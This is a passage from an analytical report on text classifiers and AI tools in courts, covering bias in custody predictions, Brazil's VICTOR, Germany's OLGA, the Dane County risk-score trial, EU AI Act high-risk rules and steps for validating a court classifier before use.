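| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.3% | 48.9% | 17.6 | 31.7% | 34.5% | 2.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25.5% | 33.0% | 7.5 | 27.3% | 30.2% | 2.9 |
| Llama 3.3 | 37.7% | 40.7% | 3.0 | 38.5% | 41.6% | 3.0 |

On average, the names made no difference to Llama's gap, but they added about five points in the mother's favour for GPT-5 nano and Gemini, and about 15 for Claude Haiku. They did not favour the mother for every problem. Claude Haiku gave Adam 19% of the care when he injected drugs, but gave Eve only 5% when she did.

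The largest differences need checking before anyone treats them as bias. Claude Haiku gave a parent who had been violent to the other parent 27% of the care if the violent parent was called Adam, 68% if called Eve and 30% if called Parent2. It seems odd that a violent mother would get most of the care, and one possible explanation is a mix-up over which parent the first number in the ratio referred to. If Eve's 68% was really Adam's share, hers was 32%, close to Parent2's 30%. The same reversal would turn her 60% for controlling the children's contacts into 40%, compared with 38% for Parent2. The researchers generally did not keep the full text of successful answers, which would have shown whether the numbers were reversed. They call their results preliminary and did not test for statistical significance.

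### Accurate predictions of unequal decisions

A model can make more errors for one group than for another, as the Swiss model does for Italian speakers. Comparing error rates reveals this if the groups are large enough. But the comparison takes the court's past decisions as the correct answers, so it can't reveal whether those decisions treated the groups unequally.

Suppose two groups of claimants each bring 1,000 claims, of which 400 deserve to succeed. The courts uphold all 400 in the first group but only 200 in the second. A classifier that predicts every decision correctly has an error rate of zero for both groups, even though it predicts that 200 good claims in the second group will fail. Its forecasts are accurate, but if the court uses them to decide which claims deserve a closer look, they help the inequality continue.

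In a study of asylum decisions that Zambrano describes, Barale, Rovatsos and Bhuta found that the judge's identity and the hearing date predicted the outcome better than the grounds for persecution did. When they kept only the cases of six judges, three who granted asylum very often and three who rarely or never did, the model's F1 rose from 89.8 to 93.8 because the judges' habits were easier to learn. Minors and LGBTQIA+ claimants came before the strict judges disproportionately often, but they did much better before the lenient ones.

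Unequal outcomes alone don't prove unequal treatment. Most of the French rulings placed children with their mothers, but the parents' requests and the children's wishes were the most useful features for predicting the rulings. Without these features, the general random forest's macro-F1 fell from 0.79 to 0.61. If fewer fathers than mothers ask for sole custody, fewer will get it even if judges are fair. To separate the effect of different requests from that of unequal treatment, researchers need to compare similar cases, ideally ones assigned to judges at random.

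More Italian training cases would probably reduce the Swiss model's errors for Italian speakers, but training a model on more decisions by the same asylum judges would only make its predictions match their decisions more closely.

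## Classifiers at work in courts, and what their errors do

Most of the software described so far is designed to identify the winner of a case. According to their operators, the systems courts use have the narrower job of sorting files so that staff can deal with similar cases together. A sorting error can still cause someone to lose a case, and the courts publish very little about how often their systems make errors.

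### Matching appeals to themes in Brazil

Brazil's Supreme Court receives about 42,000 cases every half-year. Sorting them takes staff 22,000 hours, or about half an hour each, according to *VICTOR* (Luz de Araujo, de Campos and colleagues, 2020). Part of the job is matching an appeal to a "theme", a numbered legal question that the court answers once for all similar appeals. The VICTOR system, developed with the University of Brasília, suggests the theme.

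The research version classified appeals by word frequencies rather than with a transformer, because many appeals contain dozens of documents, too long for the neural networks the researchers considered. Luz de Araujo and colleagues used 45,532 appeals and trained a separate yes-or-no classifier for each of 28 frequent themes, plus one for everything else. The best method, XGBoost, had an average F1 of 0.90, weighted by theme size, with scores for individual themes from 0.69 to almost 1.

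In May 2025 Coelho, who was writing a master's dissertation on VICTOR, sent the court eleven questions about it. The court answered in June that the system was fully in service. VICTOR suggests a theme as soon as an appeal enters the court's digital system, and an analyst decides whether the theme fits. The court put the accuracy at around 90% for the busiest themes and said that its own legal specialists check it. The court does not publish an account of the system's errors, on the grounds that VICTOR only makes suggestions.

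The 90% figure comes from the court itself, which did not give the number of appeals behind it or say how often analysts reject a suggestion. Coelho did not ask which type of model the court now runs, so the court may have replaced the word-frequency version.

Macedo, in a University of Brasília dissertation, traces the court's move from classifiers such as VICTOR to MARIA, a generative tool with a wider role that the court launched in December 2024. MARIA drafts summaries of the justices' opinions and reports on appeals, and makes a first analysis of some constitutional complaints.

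### Diesel and flight claims in Germany

German car owners sued several manufacturers over software that cut a diesel engine's emissions only during official tests. By 2023 the Higher Regional Court in Stuttgart had more than 13,000 of these appeals pending. Law firms reused templates, so the files were very similar. But one appeal document could exceed 180 pages, and the decisive details were not always in the same place.

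The court responded with OLGA, an assistant it developed with IBM from 2022. According to Spoenle's *Artificial intelligence in proceedings relating to the so-called ‘Dieselgate’ scandal*, OLGA reads the first judgment, the grounds of appeal and the reply, and extracts details such as the engine type, the emissions standard and whether the manufacturer recalled the car. It then assigns the appeal to a group. The judges chose the details and defined the groups from their own case law, and they can see where in the file each extracted detail appears. If OLGA finds contradictory values, it leaves the grouping to the judge, a kind of abstention that needs no confidence score.

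OLGA is therefore closer to a search tool with fixed rules than to a classifier trained on outcomes. Spoenle credits it with "semantic capabilities" but does not name the model or give an error rate. The higher courts in Stuttgart and Karlsruhe were using OLGA in April 2025, according to the Landtag von Baden-Württemberg's *Einsatz von Künstlicher Intelligenz (KI) in der Justiz Baden-Württemberg* (2025), a parliamentary paper with the state justice ministry's answers. The ministry also said it was not pursuing systems that propose decisions.

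Frauke, short for "Frankfurt's electronic judgment configurator" (IBM, *KI basierte Massenverarbeitung in der Justiz*, 2024), is a similar system that handles air passengers' compensation claims at the local court in Frankfurt. According to a statement to the parliament of North Rhine-Westphalia, such systems analyse and classify the pleadings, after which the court can offer the judge matching blocks of text or case law. In 2026 Spoenle still counted Frauke among the initiatives "looking to provide" local courts near major airports with help like OLGA's. Neither OLGA nor Frauke seems to have a public error rate.

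### A before-and-after study in Ecuador

The most favourable figures come from *Evaluating AI decision tools in Ecuador’s courts* (Rodríguez-Salcedo, Martínez-Bonilla and colleagues, 2025), which compared 25 cases from before the courts adopted AI support with 25 later ones, matched by jurisdiction and type of procedure. The average length of a case fell from 72.4 days to 48.9, and agreement between evaluators rose from a kappa of 0.65 to 0.80.

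However, Rodríguez-Salcedo and colleagues never name the tool, explain what it decides or measure how often it is right, so readers can't tell whether it is a transformer. They had no comparison group of courts without the tool, and extra staff or a change in procedure could also have shortened the cases. The kappas come from only five pairs of cases. The t value reported for the time saved, 5.2, is also wrong, since the published averages and standard deviations give 6.9. The cases did get faster, but the study is very weak evidence that AI was the reason.

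### How a wrong label becomes a wrong result

Errors can first do harm in triage. Suppose an appeal to Brazil's Supreme Court turns on an unusual tax question, and VICTOR suggests a theme about a common one. If the analyst accepts the suggestion, the appellant gets an answer to the wrong question or waits for a ruling that won't help. If VICTOR made 20,000 suggestions a year and 10% were wrong, analysts who caught nine in ten of the errors would still miss 200 a year.

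VICTOR automatically stops suggesting themes that seldom come up, which avoids some of these errors. But in the published design each theme has its own classifier, so the classifiers for common themes keep running and could still suggest one of those themes for an appeal on a rare question.

Triage can also come close to deciding a case, as in Stuttgart. Since 2023, owners can claim a small part of the purchase price, but nothing if the value of their use of the car plus its resale value exceeds what they paid. Suppose an owner paid €30,000, has had €14,000 worth of use, and could still sell the car for €12,000. The total is €26,000, so a claim remains. If OLGA misreads the car's model and a price database returns €17,000 instead, the total is €31,000 and the appeal is grouped with those where no damage is left. The judges have a template decision for that group, which rejects the appeal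 without a hearing. A judge who checks the car's model against the file would notice the error, but one working through a hundred similar files might not check. The opposite error leads only to an unnecessary hearing.

The second place is advice. In the imaginary 1,000 appeals from the first section, the classifier labels 834 "will be affirmed", and 132 of those (16%) would have succeeded. The success rate across all 1,000 is 22%, so the label lowers an appellant's chance much less than a reader might assume. If a successful appeal is worth €20,000 and bringing one costs €2,500, appealing pays off on average if the chance of success is above 12.5%. An appellant with a 16% chance should still appeal, but one who sees only "will be affirmed" may well give up.

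If all 834 gave up, the court would hear only the 166 appeals that the classifier had flagged as reversals. It would reverse 88 of them, a success rate of 53%, and the next version of the classifier would train on those 166 cases. No statistic would show that the label had discouraged 132 appeals that would have succeeded, because an appeal that nobody brings has no outcome.

The third place a classifier can be used is in a recommendation to the judge. Its labels can be checked only against what courts decide, so a recommendation can affect its own measured accuracy. A judge who sees "affirm" may affirm because of it, and the label then counts as correct. How often this happens depends on how much judges rely on software.

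### What judges did with a risk score

The best evidence comes from a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, though it tested a risk score rather than a text classifier. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) uses a person's age and criminal history to estimate the risk that they will miss a court date or commit a new offence after release. A fixed formula combines these scores with local policy and recommends either cash bail, where the person must deposit money to go free, or release on a signature.

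*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) describes an experiment in which court employees numbered cases in order of arrival. The judge received a printout of the scores, the recommendation and the facts behind them only for even-numbered cases, and was free to ignore the recommendation.

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed interim data on 1,891 cases. The software had computed a recommendation for every case, including those where the judge never saw it, so they could compare the two groups. The percentages below follow from their counts:

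| | Judge did not see the recommendation | Judge saw it |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Decision matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Judge imposed cash bail | 25.2% | 25.6% |
| Judge imposed cash bail when the score recommended it | 43% | 52% |
| Judge chose release when the score recommended it | 85% | 89% |

Seeing the recommendation raised the judge's agreement with it by 5.6 percentage points (standard error 2.0). That removed nearly a fifth of the disagreements, but the judge still departed from the recommendation in about a quarter of cases. The overall use of cash bail hardly changed, but the judge imposed it on a different set of defendants.

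It is harder to tell whether the decisions got better, because nobody can observe how a person on cash bail would have behaved if released on a signature. Ben-Michael and colleagues solve this with the random assignment. Suppose that, without the score, a judge releases 700 of 1,000 people and 600 of them cause no problems. With the score, the judge releases 750 of another 1,000 and 640 cause no problems. Both groups should contain about the same number of people who would behave well if released, so the score spares about 40 people needless bail. Bad releases rise from 100 to 110, so the score prevents about 30 errors on balance, even though the total number of errors remains unknown.

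In the real data, the judge made errors at the same rate with and without the score. Ben-Michael and colleagues also estimated that the score alone would have done worse than the judge, particularly by imposing cash bail on people who would have committed no offence. Replacing the judge with a large language model also gave worse results.

This is good evidence that a judge can see a recommendation, move towards it a little and decide no better. It is weaker evidence about text classifiers. The PSA printout listed a few facts that the judge could check quickly, whereas a label drawn from forty pages of pleadings is harder to question. A judge might therefore trust the label less, or might rely on it more to avoid reading the pleadings. Judges may also differ in how they respond to recommendations. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) adds simulated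 judges to the Dane County data, with some decisions that simply copy the recommendation, to measure how much the estimated effect would change. *Triage Score* (2026) reports a second randomised trial of the PSA, in Utah, and uses it to look for ways to improve the instrument.

The Dane County figures allow a rough calculation for the 1,000 appeals, 210 of which the classifier mislabels. If judges dropped their disagreements with the classifier as often as in Dane County, about 39 of those 210 rulings would change to match the label. In about 25 of the 39, the appellant would lose an appeal they would otherwise have won. The classifier's measured accuracy would rise from 79% to 83% without any change to the software.

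A judge can learn something from a risk score because it predicts whether a person will return to court, which is outside the judge's control. A judge can use a classifier trained on case outcomes only to see how colleagues have usually ruled, which is useful for consistency.

### The case for using them

Delay also harms everyone waiting for a ruling. An owner who waits three years for a decision on a diesel car may have sold or scrapped it by then. Of more than 28,000 diesel appeals filed in Stuttgart, fewer than 5,000 were left in autumn 2025, and Spoenle gives the OLGA software part of the credit. Its share is uncertain, because the Federal Court of Justice had settled the main legal question in 2023 and new diesel cases became much rarer in 2025. But OLGA did take over the task of searching 180-page documents for an engine type, which doesn't require a judge.

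Consistency is another advantage. The rulings of the two custody judges in Lyon suggest that a result can depend on who hears the case. A tool that groups similar cases lets a panel notice when it is about to treat two of them differently. OLGA does this without predicting anything, by listing all appeals with the same engine, emissions standard and recall history.

A classifier's error rate is fairly judged against that of the people who would otherwise do the work. Analysts who spend half an hour on each appeal also choose wrong themes, and a classifier that is wrong 10% of the time may be better or worse than they are. Experts' intuitions about the task can also be wrong. Specialists at Brazil's Supreme Court expected pages outside five main types of document to be of little use for finding the theme. When Luz de Araujo and colleagues tested this on 1,486 appeals, the weighted F1 was 0.90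 with those pages and 0.85 without them.

When researchers compared a judge with the score in Dane County, the judge was more accurate. That result may not apply to sorting files, which is more repetitive and needs less judgment. But it shows that human error is a reason to measure the error rates of both people and classifiers. The Brazilian court has published no such comparison.

People and software also make different kinds of mistakes. Ten analysts who each misread 5% of appeals will mostly misread different ones. A classifier that misreads a certain phrase does so in every appeal that contains it, so when a law firm files 500 claims from one template, all 500 can go to the wrong group. Such an error is easier to find and correct than scattered ones, if somebody is looking for it.

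### Reasons, appeals and changes in the law

A judgment has to explain why one side lost, and a classifier's label doesn't give that explanation. Supporters reply that the judge still writes the reasons, which is a good answer if the judge reaches a view before seeing the label. A judge who sees the label first may look for reasons that fit it, and readers could not tell this from the written judgment. Coelho quotes the Brazilian jurist Lenio Streck, a prominent critic of AI in law, who asks how an algorithm would recognise that a case differs from the precedent it resembles. This is the weak point of matching cases by similarity, because two appeals can share nearly all their words and differ in the one fact that takes the second outside the precedent's rule.

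A litigant can hardly challenge a label that she never sees. VICTOR stores its suggestions, and the court told Coelho that it could open the code to an audit if its senior administration ordered it. But an appellant whose case was assigned to the wrong theme would first have to learn that software had suggested that theme. OLGA's output is easier to check because every extracted value is linked to a passage that the judge, and in principle the parties, can read.

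One objection to these classifiers is that they could freeze the law, because a classifier trained on past rulings will keep recommending them. The Stuttgart appeals show how quickly this could matter. Until June 2023, German courts required car owners to show that the manufacturer had acted with intent. The Federal Court of Justice then allowed compensation of 5% to 15% of the purchase price without proof of intent. A classifier trained on earlier appeals would have been as outdated as a custody model trained before the Czech reform.

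OLGA could adapt quickly because judges had written the rules that defined its groups. The project team began revising them as soon as the court published its reasons, and the panels agreed on an order asking the parties for details missing from the files. Even before the ruling, the Stuttgart judges had cut back on using OLGA for rejections without a hearing, after an adviser to the EU's Court of Justice questioned the existing case law. A person had to notice that the law was about to change, because the 13,000 files contained no sign of it.

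Consistency can also slow the law's development. Rodríguez-Salcedo and colleagues warn that the higher agreement they measured might leave less room for different interpretations. New law often starts when a judge departs from the usual result and an appeal court agrees. If labels make such departures rarer, fewer of these cases reach the higher courts, and the training data also become more uniform.

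Medvedeva and colleagues, who ran the public forecasting site for the European Court of Human Rights, oppose using machine learning for judicial decisions where human rights are at stake. Where courts already use it, the group wants rules to ensure that no decision rests solely on a prediction. Medvedeva (2024), in *Legal technologies and their (potential) impact on legal practice*, also lists over-reliance and unreliable updates among the risks, and criticises prediction systems for being designed without a particular purpose or user. By contrast, the judges in Stuttgart helped to design OLGA from the first workshops, and the resulting tool finds engine types and leaves the ruling to them.

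## What the law requires before a court may use a classifier

The EU's AI Act, a 2024 regulation, contains the most detailed rules on AI in courts. It allows courts to use classifiers but imposes many duties on any system it classes as high-risk. Whether a system is high-risk depends on the purpose its developer intends, so the same fine-tuned BERT could be high-risk in one product and unregulated in another. Annex III lists the high-risk purposes. Point 8(a) covers AI that helps a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a concrete set of facts. It also covers similar uses in arbitration and other out-of-court dispute resolution.

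The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain this wording with examples from courts. The Commission put the draft out for consultation in May 2026, and the final version may differ. The guidelines aren't binding. According to the accompanying *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026), only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

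On the Commission's reading, a tool that helps with either the research or the application of the law can be high-risk even if it doesn't recommend a decision. Court-appointed experts count as acting for the court, so their AI tools can also fall under point 8(a). The parties and their lawyers don't count as acting for the court, so a law firm can run a forecasting tool on a client's appeal without any of the duties under this heading.

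### Exemptions for narrow and preparatory tasks

Article 6(3) of the Act lets a developer take a listed system out of the high-risk class if it does one of these things:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting documents into fixed folders.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already finished, for example by polishing the style of a judgment.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace or influence a finished human assessment without proper human review.
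- It prepares for an assessment, for instance by indexing the file.

The developer decides alone whether an exemption applies. It must write down its reasons, enter the system in an EU database and show the assessment to national authorities if they ask. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, shortened the database entry but kept these obligations.

Software that suggests rulings stays high-risk even if a judge reads every suggestion, because the Commission treats human oversight as one of the requirements for high-risk systems, not as a reason to exempt them.

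A system that profiles people cannot qualify for any of the four exemptions. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their reliability, behaviour or economic situation. If a tribunal's software sorted claims partly by how reliable each claimant seemed, it would be high-risk even if it did nothing else.

Developers also can't avoid the duties by splitting a product into parts that look harmless on their own. The European Commission gives the example of software for repetitive cases that extracts facts, clusters similar claims, searches for earlier decisions, and prepares text for the ruling based on how the earlier cases ended. A tool that only extracted facts and clustered claims could be exempt, but the combined product is high-risk because its joint output may influence the ruling.

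### Triage, statistics and suggested verdicts

| Use | Likely position under the draft guidelines | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting new claims by type of case | Within point 8(a), but exempt | Advice on admissibility, scoring of claims, or profiling |
| Labelling finished cases for statistics | Outside point 8(a) | Using the labels to suggest results in live cases |
| Suggesting a verdict | High-risk, with no exemption | Nothing, including review by a judge |

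The triage example in the guidelines is a system that labels new claims by type, such as contract or inheritance. It loses the exemption if it also recommends whether a claim is admissible, unless it makes only technical checks. The Commission also doubts that scoring or ranking material is a narrow procedural task. A tool that ranked claims by their estimated chance of success would probably be high-risk, even if the court described it as a way to manage the queue.

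Tools that courts already use show how small the difference between exempt and high-risk can be. OLGA, the German assistant for diesel appeals, extracts details and groups similar files, so it looks exempt. But judges in Stuttgart have a template for rejecting the appeals in one of the groups, and a regulator could treat the grouping and the template as one system. Brazil's VICTOR matches each appeal to a numbered legal question and so, in effect, to a precedent. EU law does not cover Brazilian courts, but an equivalent tool in the EU would probably be high-risk, because the Commission puts software that suggests precedents from the facts of a case in that class.

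The guidelines give no example of labelling case outcomes for statistics, but the Commission excludes bodies that manage the courts rather than decide cases, and it requires a sufficiently direct link between the tool and judicial reasoning. A classifier that a ministry uses to count how many tribunal claims succeeded each year has no such link.

When a court uses the labels to check its judges' consistency, the exemption for detecting patterns applies only if the judge has already completed the assessment, the software merely compares it with earlier decisions, and a person properly reviews any discrepancy. Software that showed a judge before the ruling that colleagues usually dismiss such claims would fail the first condition. An analysis that evaluated the judges personally could also count as profiling, which would remove the exemption. The Commission gives the example of software that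 loses the exemption because it evaluates recruiters' personal characteristics to explain their decisions.

A tool that suggests a verdict is clearly high-risk, and the Commission also classes software that drafts rulings as high-risk, even for small claims and undisputed debts. But a tool that reads a judge's finished draft and lists facts in the file that the draft does not address can be exempt, provided it doesn't suggest how to resolve them.

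### What the high-risk duties demand

The Act splits the duties between the provider, which develops a system or has it developed, and the deployer, which uses it. A court that builds and uses its own classifier has both sets of duties.

Article 10 of the EU AI Act requires training, validation and test data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the intended purpose. The provider must also look for biases that could lead to discrimination. Of the Act's duties, this one bears most directly on the problems with published judgments. For example, a test set made from the facts sections of finished judgments is hard to call representative if the court wants to run the classifier on claim forms.

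Testing for bias may require sensitive data such as ethnicity or health. The original Act let providers of high-risk systems process these data when strictly necessary and when synthetic or anonymised data would not be enough, as long as they deleted the data afterwards. The 2026 amendments extend this permission to deployers, so a court can compare error rates between groups itself, but they do not require it to do so.

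**Accuracy.** Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy and keep it throughout its life. The instructions for use must state that level and the metrics. Developers must also design systems that keep learning after release to limit the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. A similar problem arises when appellants give up because of a forecast, since their cases are then missing from the next training set. However, it isn't clear whether the rule covers a classifier that developers retrain from scratch every year or two.

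**Records.** The provider must write technical documentation, and the system must log events automatically. Deployers must keep the logs for at least six months. Many appeals take longer than that, so a court that wants to reconstruct what the software suggested in a disputed case needs to keep them longer.

**Human oversight.** Article 14 requires systems to be designed so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on them, and disregard or reverse their output. The Wisconsin judge in the Dane County trial could overrule the software, but moved towards its recommendations and made no better decisions. So the ability to overrule a system is weak evidence that oversight will catch its errors.

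**Impact assessment.** Before first using a high-risk system, a public body must assess its effect on fundamental rights. It must describe how and how often it will use the system, who will be affected, what harm could result, who will oversee the system and what it will do if harm occurs. Since the amendments, a court may refer to its data protection assessment instead of repeating it. The EU's AI Office must produce a template questionnaire.

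Deployers must also tell people when a high-risk system helps make decisions about them, and anyone seriously harmed by such a decision can ask what role the system played. Neither rule applies to exempt systems, so if an exempt triage tool sorts a claimant's case incorrectly, the claimant may never find out.

The provider of a court classifier checks its own compliance with these requirements and needs no outside certification. Among the Annex III uses, only biometric systems can require an independent assessor.

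### When the duties apply

The duties were to apply from 2 August 2026, but the amending regulation moved the date to 2 December 2027 for systems listed in Annex III. The EU said it did this because technical standards and national authorities were late, and because enforcing the original date would have raised costs without good cause.

Systems already in service on that date come under the Act only if their design later changes significantly, but providers and deployers of systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A court that starts using a classifier in November 2027 could therefore run it for more than two and a half years without meeting the high-risk duties. The rule gives the court a reason not to change the classifier's design, which is unfortunate if the law it was trained on changes in the meantime. Whether retraining on newer judgments counts as a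 significant change is an open question.

### Rules outside the AI Act

Brazil's National Council of Justice, which supervises most of the country's courts, regulates their use of AI through Resolution 615/2025. The resolution divides AI systems into prohibited, high-risk and low-risk. Courts may not use a system that leaves no room for human review, or one that ranks people by their behaviour or social situation to judge how plausible their claims are. A system that reaches conclusions about how the law applies to concrete facts is high-risk and needs an algorithmic impact assessment.

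The resolution treats a tool that detects relevant binding precedents as low-risk, as long as it supports staff and does not replace their assessment. The Commission's draft would probably classify the same tool as high-risk. The resolution does not bind the Supreme Court, which runs VICTOR, because the Council has no authority over that court.

Article 15 of Italy's Law 132/2025 reserves for the judge every decision on interpreting and applying the law, on weighing facts and evidence, and on the ruling itself. Until the AI Act is fully in effect, the justice ministry must authorise any trial or use of AI in the ordinary courts. The EU's delay to the Act has therefore prolonged a requirement for prior permission that the Act does not contain. Law 132/2025 does not specify what evidence of accuracy the ministry should ask for.

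France took a narrower approach in 2019. Its Law 2019-222 forbids reusing the identity data of judges and court clerks to evaluate, analyse, compare or predict their professional practices, with penalties of up to five years in prison. The Constitutional Council upheld the ban, accepting that such profiling could lead to pressure on judges or to litigants shopping for a favourable court.

The ban still allows people to predict case outcomes without using names. But it makes validation harder, because researchers can't openly publish a comparison of named judges showing whether a classifier works for one and fails for another. They need code words or a similar workaround. The ban may also hide inequality between judges from the parties, who have the strongest interest in knowing about it.

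In 2018 the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, adopted a non-binding ethical charter on AI in judicial systems. An appendix sorts uses by how much caution they need. It encourages improved search of case law, but places judge profiling and the prediction of court decisions among the uses that courts should consider only after further scientific study. The charter is older than most experiments with transformers, but their modest scores on documents written before a decision support its caution about forecasting.

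In its interim principles of December 2023, the Federal Court of Canada promised not to use AI, and automated decision-making tools in particular, to make its judgments and orders without first consulting the public. That promise is unusually concrete for a common-law court. A consultation would give lawyers and litigants a chance to ask for error rates before the court adopts a system, a chance the European rules don't guarantee. But the promise is a policy, and the court can revise it.

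### No minimum accuracy and no test dataset

None of these texts sets a minimum accuracy for a court classifier or names a dataset on which to test one. The AI Act comes closest. It requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy and provides for the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks. But the provider still picks the metric, and could report 79% accuracy on appeals without mentioning that always predicting "affirm" gives 78%.

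Legislators have a fair reason not to set a minimum accuracy in law, because no single figure suits every court. At a court that dismisses 95% of appeals, a program that always predicts "dismissed" would pass a 90% minimum. The same minimum would also block a classifier with 85% accuracy at a court where half the appeals succeed, even if the staff who now do the work are less accurate. A useful threshold would have to depend on the court's base rate, how serious each kind of error is and how well the staff it assists perform.

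Technical standards could supply the missing method. Under the Act, a system that follows an official European standard is presumed to meet the matching legal requirement. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated on 21 October 2026, lists only one such standard for high-risk AI as published. That standard came out in October 2026 and covers quality management, meaning how a provider organises its work. The other standards were still in development, after the European standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025.

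ISO/IEC TS 4213, an international specification from 2022, describes how to measure and compare classifier performance, but it has no pass mark and no legal test cases. For now, a provider that wants to show its court classifier is accurate enough has to choose the cases, metric and threshold itself, then defend those choices to a regulator that has no official benchmark either.

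## How to validate a classifier before use

A legal advice charity is considering software to help it choose which clients to support in an appeal. The developer reports that its fine-tuned BERT gave the right label to 79% of published appeals. This figure doesn't measure how often the software will be right about the charity's clients, or how much its mistakes will harm them. The charity can find out in nine steps, which it should take in order because testing on the wrong documents in step 2 would make every later result meaningless.

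| Step | Failure it catches |
|---|---|
| 1. Fix the user, the decision and the moment of use | A good score on a task that nobody has |
| 2. Test only on documents available at that moment | A macro-F1 of 0.92 that drops to 0.64 on documents from before the ruling |
| 3. Split by date and keep all claims from one case together | Testing on facts the model trained on |
| 4. Compare with the base rate, a word-count model and lawyers given the same input | 79% accuracy where always answering "affirm" gives 78% |
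| 5. Audit for leakage | Predictions that depend on a word such as "represented" |
| 6. Check calibration and set a threshold for abstaining | 99% confidence in a wrong answer |
| 7. Report errors by outcome, group, region and year | A good average that hides poor results for Italian speakers |
| 8. Run the software silently on pending cases | Problems that appear only with live files |
| 9. Monitor, and define when to stop | Forecasts based on law that has changed |

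### The user, the documents and the split

Medvedeva and McBride end their review of the field with a checklist for developers:

- **End-user:** establish who will use the system.
- **Application:** define its purpose and the stage of the case at which people will use it.
- **Data:** check that the test set mirrors what the user has at that stage.
- **Explainability:** decide whether the system has to explain its predictions, and how.
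- **Ethics:** identify the benefits and harms to individuals, to the law and to society.

The first two answers largely determine the third. The charity's caseworkers choose whom to support soon after the lower court rules, so the test input is its ruling. A large law firm might instead test on its own written submissions. Someone thinking of applying to the European Court of Human Rights has only their own account and the national courts' decisions, usually in the national language.

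Medvedeva and McBride apply this rule strictly only to the test set. They accept that training on finished judgments may improve a system, even though these judgments are imperfect data. The charity can therefore train on thousands of published judgments and keep its few hundred client files for testing.

Whether the software needs to give reasons also depends on the user. A lawyer can supply their own reasons, but people without a lawyer need an explanation grounded in law to understand a forecast. Medvedeva and McBride know of no system whose explanations are grounded in law, concern future judgments and have passed a suitable test of soundness. The charity should therefore not give the forecasts directly to clients.

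The rule about available documents is easy to break by accident. To avoid this, Lera and colleagues removed the filing that recorded each outcome and everything else filed on or after that date. They also calculated the success rates of judges, law firms and similar cases only from cases that had ended before the new case began. If a law firm had won 30% of its cases by 2019 and 60% by 2022, a forecast for a 2019 case that used the 2022 figure would include later results, possibly even the result of that case.

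Lera and colleagues split their data by date. They also kept all documents from one case together, even when choosing the model's settings, a stage where this is easy to forget.

### Baselines and the leakage audit

The base rate depends on whether the tester counts cases, documents or clients. Settlements make up 34% of the cases that Lera and colleagues collected, but 45% of the documents in their test set come from settled cases. The test cases are more recent, and long cases contribute more documents than short ones. Their model's 61% accuracy is also measured per document, so it should be compared with the 45%. The charity needs one forecast per client, so it should count clients.

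The word-count model is easy to build and has matched or beaten transformers in several studies. If it does as well as BERT on the charity's files, the charity should use it, because a lawyer can read its list of weighted phrases.

Comparing a classifier with lawyers takes more cases than researchers usually collect. Suppose the classifier is right 65% of the time and lawyers 55%, and their errors are independent. A test on 200 cases has only about an even chance of showing a statistically significant difference. Raising that chance to 80% takes roughly 380 cases.

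The charity can audit for leakage as Watson and colleagues did, by looking for giveaway phrases and retesting the model without them. Documents from before the ruling need an audit too, because a clerk may have scanned the file after the case closed, or someone may have updated a status field in it later.

For a large language model, the safest test cases are those decided after its training cutoff. Watson and colleagues point out that the training data can include both a ruling and commentary published after it.

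### From the costs of mistakes to a threshold

The charity can make two kinds of mistake. It can support an appeal that fails, which gives the client false hope and a bill, or it can turn away a client who would have won. Suppose the second mistake costs four times as much as the first. If an appeal has a probability p of success, supporting it has an expected cost of 1 − p, and refusing has an expected cost of 4p. The charity should support the appeal if

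4p > 1 − p, or p > 0.2

In general, the threshold is the cost of a false hope divided by the sum of the two costs. For the earlier €20,000 appeal that costs €2,500 to bring, this again gives 12.5%.

The table applies the four-to-one ratio to the 1,000 imaginary appeals, of which 220 would succeed. The last row is a hypothetical case in which the same classifier, with its threshold lowered to 20%, finds 154 of those 220 but raises more false alarms.

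| Rule | Missed wins | False hopes | Accuracy | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support nobody | 220 | 0 | 78% | 880 |
| Support everybody | 0 | 780 | 22% | 780 |
| Support if success is more likely than failure | 132 | 78 | 79% | 606 |
| Support if success is above 20% | 66 | 246 | 69% | 510 |

Accuracy falls by ten points between the last two rows, but the clients are better off.

The table also shows how many errors the charity can accept. Without software, its best policy is to support everybody, at a cost of 780. The classifier is worth using only if the number of false hopes plus four times the number of missed wins is below 780. If it misses 100 wins, it can raise at most 379 false hopes.

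A fixed limit on errors ignores these costs. In January 2020, the French justice ministry answered a question from the deputy Houbron, *Place des algorithmes dans le secteur juridique*, by saying that 20% wrong answers was too many for a decision aid. It was referring to a 2016 experiment by London researchers on European judges. The ministry called the experiment HART, but the description fits the study by Aletras and colleagues, which reached 79% accuracy. Neither classifier in the table would meet the ministry's limit, although both are cheaper for clients than any policy without software.

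The charity's trustees should set the cost ratio, since it is a judgment about clients' interests. They may want a lower threshold for an eviction case than for an invoice dispute. According to Demir, calibrated probabilities let the user choose how cautious a system should be.

This works only if the probabilities are calibrated near the threshold. The charity can take the test appeals with scores between 15% and 25% and check whether about a fifth succeeded. With 100 such appeals, the observed share could differ from 20% by eight points through chance alone.

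The charity can also let the software abstain and pass the case to a lawyer. Suppose a review costs €1,000, which is 0.4 times the cost of a false hope, and always gives the right answer. Review then has the lowest expected cost for every appeal with a probability of success between 10% and 60%. Below 10%, refusing the appeal has a lower expected cost than review, and above 60%, supporting it does.

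Real reviews are less reliable, so the band should be narrower. Lawyers who read a single document predict outcomes little better than chance, so the reviewer needs information the software did not have, such as from an interview with the client.

### How many test cases are enough

For large tests, a simpler formula than the Wilson interval is accurate enough. For a share p measured on n cases, the 95% margin of error is about

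1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

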